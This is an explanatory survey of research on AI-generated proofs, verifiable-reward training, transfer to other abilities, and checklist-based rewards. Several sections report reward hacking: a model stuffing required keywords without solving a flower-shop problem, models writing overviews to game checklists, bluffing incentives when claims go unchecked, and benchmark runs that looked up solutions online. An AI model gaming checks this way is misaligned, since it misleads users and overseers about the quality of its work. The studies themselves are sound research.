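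So mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, and theorems that assumed it now hold unconditionally. But mathematicians don't yet have an explanation. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can understand and share. A mathematician can in principle work through an ordinary proof and be convinced by its reasons, without taking anyone's word for the result. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the Lean checks, but this replaces trust in another mathematician with trust in software and doesn't teach them the argument.

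Klowden and Tao had made a more general version of this argument months earlier. Human proofs usually include looser material around their strict logic, such as why the method works, where else it might apply and what motivated it. They warn that an AI trained only on formal correctness could write "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but offer much less insight than one would expect. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose verified solutions to problems from the 2024 IMO contained redundant and inexplicable steps. They don't compare it with the same system trained on a different reward, so the example shows that valid proofs can be unhelpful but doesn't show that training on validity was the cause.

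Tao's later essay suggests why this problem has only now become serious. In the past, people who solved a hard problem usually developed new techniques, taught them to students and connected the result to other work, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable proxy for progress in understanding. If a system can solve problems without anyone going through that process, the number of solved problems can rise without a matching gain in understanding.

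### Explaining a proof after it has been checked

The natural reply is that understanding can come later. The first version of a proof is often clumsy, and Alpöge himself expects that most of this one will turn out to be unnecessary, according to Landymore. (Landymore also reports that he had been joking when he put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, and that the real figure is about 60,000.)

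Events have partly supported this reply. On 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that it proves the same statements. Formal proofs have the advantage that people can rewrite them freely and a computer will catch any mistake they introduce.

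The same group also produced an edition meant for reading, which has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact edition. Some of the cuts that shorten a proof evidently remove things that help a reader.

Mathematicians have dealt before with computer proofs that nobody could check by hand. Klowden and Tao cite the proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, which were controversial at first. Mathematicians came to accept such proofs after developing new standards, such as publishing code that others can run and separating the calculations from the ideas. But most of those standards were for deciding whether to trust a result, and the Lean checks have already settled that question for the Riemann hypothesis.

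Tao regards a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. He suggests testing whether a result is ready to publish by asking whether its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He also thinks the most valuable stage comes much later, when mathematicians find the right proof of a theorem, connect it with related results and put it in textbooks. He expects AI to help least with this stage, because it depends on broad agreement among people.

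That agreement takes experts' time, which is scarce. The Erdős problems database, a public collection of open problems, already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, and no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for many of them. The Riemann hypothesis will attract far more attention than most theorems, so a proof of it is more likely to be followed by an explanation. Less famous results might wait much longer.

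Rubinstein has begun an explanation with help from Claude and two other AI tools. His draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and aims for the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms. It does not yet prove any of the thirteen outright.

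## Effects of checkable training on a model's other abilities

Training a model on final answers in mathematics may also change how it follows instructions, holds a conversation or responds to a question it can't answer. Better reasoning might improve these abilities. But because the checker doesn't score them, they might instead get worse, as picture quality did when researchers trained an image generator without a KL penalty.

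### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models that developers had trained for reasoning. They used three groups of tests: mathematics, other reasoning (such as coding, science and planning), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage. For each group they calculated

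relative gain = average over the tests of (score after − score before) / score before

and then compared the gain with the one in mathematics:

Transferability Index = 100 × relative gain in the other group / relative gain in mathematics

An index of 50 means that scores on the other tests improved half as much, in relative terms, as scores on the mathematics tests. A negative index means that scores on the other tests fell while mathematics scores rose.

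Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices than models trained with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions word by word. Many of the fine-tuned models had a negative index on the non-reasoning tasks. But the models also differed in size, data and starting point, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with about 47,000 mathematics problems. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further to act as an assistant. They trained one copy to imitate solutions that reached the right answer, written by the larger Qwen3-32B, and trained another copy with RLVR on the same problems.

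| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising made-up facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

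The RLVR model improved on every test in the table, including the four non-reasoning tasks, where the fine-tuned model got much worse. Its index for those four tasks was 29.3, but it would be about 5 without CoQA. CoQA's rise from 10.0 to 28.2 counts as a gain of 182%, while IFEval's rise of 0.8 points counts as 1%.

The index can also rank models misleadingly. A second fine-tuned copy, trained to imitate solutions without the long reasoning, lost 45% of its non-reasoning scores on average, while the first lost 65%. The second still has the lower index (−250, compared with −41) because the index divides by the improvement in mathematics, which was far larger for the first.

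The fine-tuned models had moved much further from the base model's behaviour than the RLVR models had. In the RLVR model's reply to a request for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, only 14 tokens ranked differently among the candidate tokens than they had before training. The fine-tuned model's reply had 158 such tokens, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suit a mathematics problem better than an email.

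### Replications with mixed results

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the RLVR training with the same problems and base model. They also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that could already follow instructions.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
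| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing when appropriate) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

This time Qwen's scores fell 6.6 points on IFEval and 6.7 on HaluEval, after rising on both in the first study. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on planning, tool use and common sense about time. Cheng and colleagues conclude that success in the training domain doesn't reliably predict performance in other domains.

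The two studies also report different starting scores for Qwen. The same base model scored 10.7 on ACPBench in the first study and 54.3 in the second, while the scores after training were nearly identical, at 65.4 and 66.1. The difference at the start must come from how the two teams ran or scored the test, so most of the 55-point gain in planning that Huan and colleagues measured was probably not better planning. The base model may have given its answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. The large gains on CoQA may be inflated for the same reason, since the base model's starting score was very low in both studies.

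Some of the losses from fine-tuning may be artefacts of scoring too. Both of Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored 0.0 on HaluEval and on a science test. Even a much weaker model should get some of these questions right by luck, so a zero suggests that the scoring program found no usable answers.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that only reinforcement learning transfers well. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 correct mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics but worse at following instructions, much as in the first study. After eight passes, its IFEval score had recovered to 68.9, above its starting level of 64.2. Its HaluEval score rose from 54.7 to 72.8, whereas the fine-tuned model in Huan and colleagues' study had scored 2.3. The longer training also made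 the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, sometimes reasoning that its answer was "for educational purposes".

Ren and colleagues also trained a model on only the final write-ups of the solutions, with the long reasoning removed. This model scored 17.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 66.0 for the model trained on the full reasoning, but it followed instructions better (71.7) and its answers to everyday requests got higher scores from a preference model.

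Reinforcement learning's advantage over fine-tuning may come partly from training on more examples. In Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, RLVR on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve other kinds of test from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse. But RLVR generated eight solutions per problem, and fine-tuning on as many, including wrong ones, transferred about equally well. Fine-tuning on the best mixture of data did better than RLVR. Nine tenths of that mixture came from the RLVR-trained model, though, so the result depended partly on reinforcement learning.

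Together, these studies make it likely that mathematics training helps base models with other reasoning tasks. With the doubtful tests excluded, its effects on tasks that need little reasoning are smaller, and whether they are positive or negative depends on the model and the details of the training.

### Conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, provide the cleanest evidence on conversational ability. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same method and number of prompts, varying only the kind of prompt and the reward. A larger language model then compared each copy's answers to everyday requests with those of older GPT-4 models. The last two columns give the percentage of comparisons each copy won on two sets of requests.

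| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, preference model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat requests, preference model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training with a checker made the model much better at conversation, although the training included none. Much of this gain may be because the base model was so bad at conversation. About a quarter of its answers on Arena-Hard ran to the length limit, compared with 3% after the training. A model that learns to give a complete answer and stop will win many more comparisons, whatever the subject.

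The results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation, support this explanation. Mathematics training with a checker raised its win rates only slightly, from 20.8 to 23.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 26.0 to 27.2 on Arena-Hard. Training on chat requests with a preference model raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. So checkable training seems to teach a base model some basics of answering well but does little for a model that has already learned them.

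More checkable questions would probably not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model, was trained from the same base on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields, but it scored about the same as the copy trained on mathematics (30.3 and 65.0).

Transfer in the other direction, from chat to mathematics, was surprisingly strong. The copy trained on chat requests had no reference answers, and only 4.4% of its prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, but it did as well on MATH500 as the copies trained on mathematics and only slightly worse on the harder AIME problems (11.7 against 14.3). With image generators, by contrast, rewarding the whole picture had improved the GenEval score far less than training on GenEval's checks.

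The win rates depend heavily on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the first judge, the AlpacaEval score fell from 29.9 to 8.9 for the copy trained on mathematics and from 61.2 to 21.9 for the copy trained on chat, though the order stayed the same. Neither judge was human, and none of these studies had people compare a model's writing before and after mathematics training, so the effect on longer or more creative writing is unknown.

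### Made-up answers and bluffing

The evidence on factual reliability is conflicting. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compares pairs of related models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1, and finds that the reasoning models invent facts much more often. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that reasoning models generally invent facts less often if they were fine-tuned on example solutions before reinforcement learning, and that problems appear when developers skip either stage. Both papers compare finished models, so neither isolates the effect of the checker.

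There is firmer evidence that the training makes models less likely to say when they can't answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) wrote mathematics problems that were unsolvable because information was missing or ambiguous. Standard reinforcement learning could reduce how often models declined to answer them by more than 80%. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training data restored most of the appropriate refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

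The reward explains this side effect. On an ordinary training problem, "I don't know" gets no reward and a guess is occasionally right, so training always favours guessing.

Paying the model for an answer that the checker can't confirm creates a different problem. In Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), *Honesty Is a Race*, a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it says the program is buggy, it must give an input on which the program fails, and it earns r if the input works. If it says the program is correct, it earns b without any check. On a buggy program, the second answer is a bluff that always pays. Suppose the model finds a working input with probability p. To a first approximation, training then favours looking for the bug only if

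p × r > b

When p is 0.7 and both rewards are 1, bluffing gets a reward of 1 and an honest attempt gets 0.7 on average, so the model learns to call buggy programs correct. Raising r to 1.5 increases the average reward for an honest attempt to 1.05, just enough to favour it.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, and no training run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Some runs slightly below it also recovered, because the model got better at finding bugs before it stopped trying. But the reward can be too large. When p × r was three times b, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. The models tested had at most about 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

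### Training on instructions a program can check

Many instructions are easy to check, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword. The earlier results on code did not show whether training a model to satisfy such checks would improve its answers. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tried this with ordinary text in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*.

IFEval, the usual test of this skill, has only 25 kinds of constraint. Many models scored above 80% on it, but Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had tuned their models to those particular constraints. They built IFBench, a new test with 58 other kinds, such as using two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it. For training, the researchers wrote 29 more kinds of constraint, combined them with those from IFEval, and added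 several to each request. A program checked each answer and gave a reward for every constraint the answer met.

In one example, the trained model found an easy way to satisfy the checks without doing the task. A flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and every 1-yuan price cut sells 25 more. The task was to find the price cut that maximises profit, in a response of at least 972 words with "interview" at least five times, four other keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never addressed the flower shop's problem.

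The measured effects were less extreme. These are the scores for an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3, which had already had training on preferences:

| Test | Before | Constraint checks | Checks and preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraints used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench (new constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (judged answers) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

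After training on 54 kinds of constraint, the model became much better at following kinds it had never practised, but the judged quality of its answers fell considerably. Scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by only 1 to 2 points.

In another comparison, GPT-4.1 rated answers to the test prompts as if the constraints weren't there, and preferred the untrained model's answers. This result is harder to interpret than the fall on AlpacaEval. If a user asks for a summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet, obeying will make the summary worse, and the user presumably accepts this. AlpacaEval's requests don't have these added constraints, so obeying them can't explain the fall there.

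To address this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference model to the reward. An answer that earned any reward from the checks gained 1 more if the preference model scored it above a cutoff, and lost 0.5 otherwise. Suppose that meeting the constraints is worth 1. A good answer that meets them then earns 2, and a list of keywords that meets them earns 0.5, which is still more than the 0 for a good answer that misses them. But the model now has a reason to write a good answer as well as meet the constraints.

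This recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval (last column) but gave up about three quarters of the gain on new constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues call the combination a good solution, though from the numbers it looks more like a compromise. They also suggest trying other ways to combine the two rewards.

Training a base model on the checks alone gave more uneven results. Qwen2.5-7B reached 53.7 on IFBench but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval and 15.3 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the low scores to starting from a base model. That can't fully explain the GSM8K score, because Hou and colleagues measured 88.6 for the same base model before this training. The two teams used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

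### Uneven profiles in current models

Models that can prove hard theorems still sometimes fail at tasks most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably current models handle such tasks. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

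Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models the test, which has 544 prompts in groups of four close variants. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants. Some drop is inevitable, since four independent answers that each have a 97% chance of being right would all be right only 89% of the time. But the stricter score matters more to someone who wants to leave a task to a model without checking the result.

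Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on social media, and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. A test built this way is good at finding weaknesses but can't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

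Models also show weaknesses in vision on other tests, though their size varies widely. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting connected regions in a picture, people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5, a strong model for reasoning and code, scored 3.5%. On the broader *HumanSightBench* (2026), which contains only questions that people can solve, the best of eight models got 65.6% right when it had three tries.

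Yet models are better than people at some visual judgments. *FlowBench* (2026) has questions about distances and positions after something in a scene moves. On questions about which objects are closer or further left, GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2% of the time and people 87.2%. On questions about whether objects lie within a given distance, the figures were 85.6% and 71.3%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

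The uneven profile may have causes other than training that rewards mathematics and code. Developers also choose what text and images a model learns from, how it processes pictures and how large it is, and any of these choices could produce the same pattern. The number of mugs without steam is also as easy to check as the answer to a mathematics problem, so if models are worse at counting mugs, the reason can't simply be that a program is unable to score the answer.

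To find out whether checkable training weakens visual perception or just leaves it out, researchers would have to start from one model that can read images and train several copies with equal amounts of data and computing power. One copy would get checkable mathematics and code, another would get open-ended requests with a preference model, and a third would get checkable visual questions as well as mathematics and code. The researchers would then test every copy and the untouched original on all the abilities, with people judging the open-ended answers blind. If visual perception declined only in the first copy, that copy's training probably caused the decline. If it stayed the same there and improved in the third, the weakness would come from what developers had left out of the training, and more checkable tasks would help to fix it. Yin and colleagues' experiment has this design, but it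 covers only text and has no human judges. The experiment would also need more than one starting model, since Qwen and Gemma responded so differently to the same mathematics problems.

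## Breaking quality into checklists and training on them

Developers can try to check more of what people care about than a program can check. A *rubric*, or checklist, lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain or avoid. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the results add up to a score that can serve as a training reward. This allows reinforcement learning on open-ended requests, such as medical questions, for which no program can decide whether an answer is good. The reward depends on a model's judgment, as it does with a preference model, but anyone can read the criteria and see where an answer lost points.

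### How a rubric becomes a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A language model wrote seven criteria from a reference answer and gave each a weight. The four below show how the scoring works (mEq is a unit of amount).

| Criterion | Weight |
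|---|---|
| Uses the right formula for the total amount needed | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 |
| Explains that a partial correction avoids complications | 4 |
| Shows the calculation that gives a total of 780 mEq | 3 |

A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose one answer uses the formula, recommends the right dose and explains why it is partial, but skips the calculation. It scores 14/17, or 0.82. A second answer meets all four criteria but then advises giving the remaining 630 mEq within the next hour. The small first dose was meant to avoid such rapid overcorrection, but no criterion covers it, so the second answer scores 1. Training that compares answers to the same prompt, as Flow-GRPO does with images, would make the dangerous answer more likely.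 Adding a fifth criterion, "gives no dangerous advice", with a weight of 5 would reverse the ranking, with the first answer scoring 0.86 and the second 0.77.

A weighted sum can also go wrong when the checklist is complete. An answer that never states the dose but meets the other three criteria scores 0.71, while one with only the formula and the right dose scores 0.59. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a model can learn to make up for a missed critical criterion by meeting easier ones. As one alternative, it considers grouping criteria so that an answer earns a group's weight only by meeting every criterion in the group.

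### Two experiments from 2025

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. Stronger models wrote the rubrics, which had 7.5 criteria on average, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. In one version, the reward was the weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. In another, the judge read the rubric and rated the whole answer from 1 to 10. For comparison, they trained copies of the model on ratings from a judge that had no rubric.

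They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. The whole-answer rating with a rubric did best overall. It improved scores over the rating without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

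No person judged the trained models' answers. The science test was scored against an answer key, and GPT-4o-mini, which had also supplied the training reward, graded the HealthBench answers against the physicians' criteria. If a model had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's grading mistakes, its HealthBench score could have risen without its answers getting better.

A smaller experiment compared rubrics from different sources, with 1,000 HealthBench prompts held back for testing. Training on the physicians' own rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, and training on model-written rubrics based on reference answers gave 35.9%. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer gave 32.0%, compared with 31.7% from having a judge rate each answer against the reference. Gunjal and colleagues call even this 0.3-point difference significant, but it is negligible.

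They also report that rubrics improve "alignment with human preferences". To test this, they took answers that medical practitioners had approved, made versions with planted faults, and checked whether judge models scored the originals higher. Judges of every size did better with a rubric, and small ones gained the most. This shows that a rubric helps a judge detect planted faults, which is easier than predicting which of two ordinary answers a person would prefer.

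In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) built checklists for 130,000 real requests to chatbots. For each request, small models wrote answers of varying quality, and a larger model listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. The researchers then generated two new answers per request. A judge model scored each answer 25 times on every item, and they averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item exactly, they averaged its result with the judge's score. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour the better answer in each pair.

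Combining two kinds of check, a program and a judge model with a checklist, proved useful. For example, one answer to a request to translate a greeting into Spanish was a jumble of Spanish, Chinese and other fragments. The program and the judge without a checklist both scored it 100 out of 100, but the judge scored it 0 when using the checklist.

| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
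|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge model, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Preference model (Skywork) | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklist training was the only method that improved all five scores. But the first three tests measure whether an answer satisfies stated requirements, so they resemble the training reward. The last two compare whole answers, and the preference model did better on both, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The paper's title therefore overstates the result. All five tests are scored automatically, so people did not judge these models' answers either.

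In early runs, some models learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, and these overviews met many checklist items. Viswanathan and colleagues fixed this by adding one criterion to every checklist, which requires the answer to address the request directly, leave out irrelevant material, and suit the context.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *Rubrics as Rewards*, examines what goes wrong with this kind of training. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with the weighted sum as the reward. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as in the earlier study, and others used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the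 same rubrics to the same answers.

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share of their weight that all three panel models rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. The HealthBench score peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept improving.

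The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points the answer didn't make, or accepted something on the right topic instead of the specific point required. *MetaRubric* (2026) found the second kind by deleting text from answers. A judge can still mark a criterion as met after the supporting passage is deleted, and correcting this mistake can change whether training makes the answer more or less likely.

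A better judge cannot fix a bad list, however. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original medical model with answers from the one trained with the stronger judge. When the panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. These are the average changes on a seven-point scale:

| Quality | Change after training |
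|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was on checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind of criterion, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the second kind than before. They also became longer and made more false claims. The invented answer about bicarbonate likewise includes everything on the list but adds something harmful.

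This may also explain why, in the earlier study, the HealthBench score stayed at exactly 37.2% when Gunjal and colleagues removed all the criteria that describe pitfalls to avoid. They suggest that models are bad at writing such criteria. But HealthBench gives 76% of its weight to things an answer should contain, so its score may not reflect much of what those criteria prevent.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once and did not change the balance of the rubrics to see whether quality recovered. Their overall verdicts also come from a panel of three models. These models agree with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but people might not share their judgments of whole answers. Still, the same three models judged with and without the rubric, so the reversal can't be due to a difference in the judges' ability.

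One remedy, *RubricArmor* (2026), looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at every step, so the model never trains on the same list twice. To decide when to stop training, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest having the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measuring how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This likelihood stopped rising at about the same time as the panel's scores, so it can replace an expensive panel. The measure can't reveal a missing criterion, because it uses the rubric as the target.

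### FrontierCode

The most elaborate checklist for code comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, with about 3,000 criteria. More than 20 maintainers of these projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They decided what a change must satisfy before they would merge it and how much each criterion should count.

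Some criteria are *blockers*, faults that would make a maintainer refuse the change. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, so it can't make up for a serious fault with good formatting. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Several kinds of check contribute:

- Ordinary tests check that the change works. If a correct solution uses different names, a language model can adapt the tests to fit, which would have saved the type-hint solution that failed on SWE-bench Verified.
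- The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, since a test that passes there would not have caught the problem.
- Limits on files and changed lines catch unneeded edits.
- A language model reviews qualities such as readability.

In one task, the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 kept using the new function for the first line and printing the rest directly. The output is identical, so tests of behaviour would not catch this. The maintainer made it a blocker because if someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another.

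Task authors looked for gaps in the criteria by trying to pass with deliberately bad solutions. They also wrote valid solutions that differed from the official one to see whether the criteria were too rigid.

At release in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By October, the best score on the hardest 100 was 54.6%, though on a revised benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revision gives a score of zero to runs that looked up the solution online.

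Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of FrontierCode, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Some of the new criteria cover things a careful developer would do even if the task does not mention them, such as fixing the same bug in a second place.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
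| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

Cognition has a commercial interest in these numbers, because SWE-2 is its own model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's 50.0% as nearly equal to Claude Fable 5.1's score, at a much lower price. Seven weeks later, the new version of the benchmark moved SWE-2 from third place to sixth of these eight models, which is some evidence that Cognition doesn't design the benchmark to suit its products. But the tasks are private, so outsiders can't examine the criteria.

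The table also shows something close to a training effect, because Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning. SWE-2 leads K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. The gain stayed about the same despite a large change in tasks and criteria, so it probably isn't just due to familiarity with the old version.

It is less clear how closely the scores match maintainers' decisions. Maintainers wrote the criteria, but programs and models apply them. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in accuracy but describe it inconsistently, once as a lower rate of wrong passes than SWE-Bench Pro's and once as fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. They do not report a blind comparison with merge decisions, like METR's, or a score for ordinary human changes. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the official solution differs from the change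 the project merged, so some merged human code might not get full marks.

### Whether a list can capture quality

Supporters of rubrics argue that finer criteria bring automatic scores closer to human judgment. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that rubrics capture what a check of the final answer leaves out, such as the quality of the reasoning, and cites work in which combining rubric rewards with final-answer rewards did better than using either alone. Results from images and mathematics also support this view. Soft-TIFA's questions about each atom worked better than a single question, ArtifactReward made pictures more realistic, and ProofRank's judge agreed well with people on two narrow qualities of proofs.

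The opposing view is that quality also depends on context, on taste and on how the parts fit together, and that nobody can write all of this down in advance. Part of this argument is arithmetic. Suppose a letter can have a formal or casual opening and a formal or casual ending, and readers dislike any mixture. If the criteria score the opening and the ending separately, the two consistent letters have the same total score as the two mixed ones, so no choice of weights can put both consistent letters above both mixed ones.

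A supporter of checklists can reply by adding the criterion "the tone is consistent". This works, but it requires judging the whole letter, and the next such criterion might be "the letter suits its reader". Viswanathan and colleagues' extra criterion is already of this kind. Adding "the answer is good" would make the list complete, but the list would no longer break quality into parts. The practical dispute is over how much specific criteria miss, and whether the people who wrote them could have known what to add.

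Mahmoud and colleagues argue that faults are harder to list than merits, since an answer can be misleading, bloated or subtly false in endless ways. Experience with writing rubrics supports them. Viswanathan and colleagues got better results from checklists that a model wrote after seeing some attempts than from ones based on the request alone (75.3 against 72.8 on FollowBench). *MetaRubric* revises the rubric during training in response to the model's answers. FrontierCode added more requirements in its second version, even though each task had already taken 40 hours of work. These examples suggest that a list can keep improving, but also that one fixed before training will have gaps, some of which the model will learn to exploit.

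There is also evidence that judging the answer as a whole helps. In WeGenBench, a judge that assessed each image as a whole agreed with experts' pairwise choices slightly more often than a checklist did. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the best reward came from a judge that had the rubric but rated the answer as a whole. That judge could take account of faults that no criterion mentioned or parts that did not fit together.

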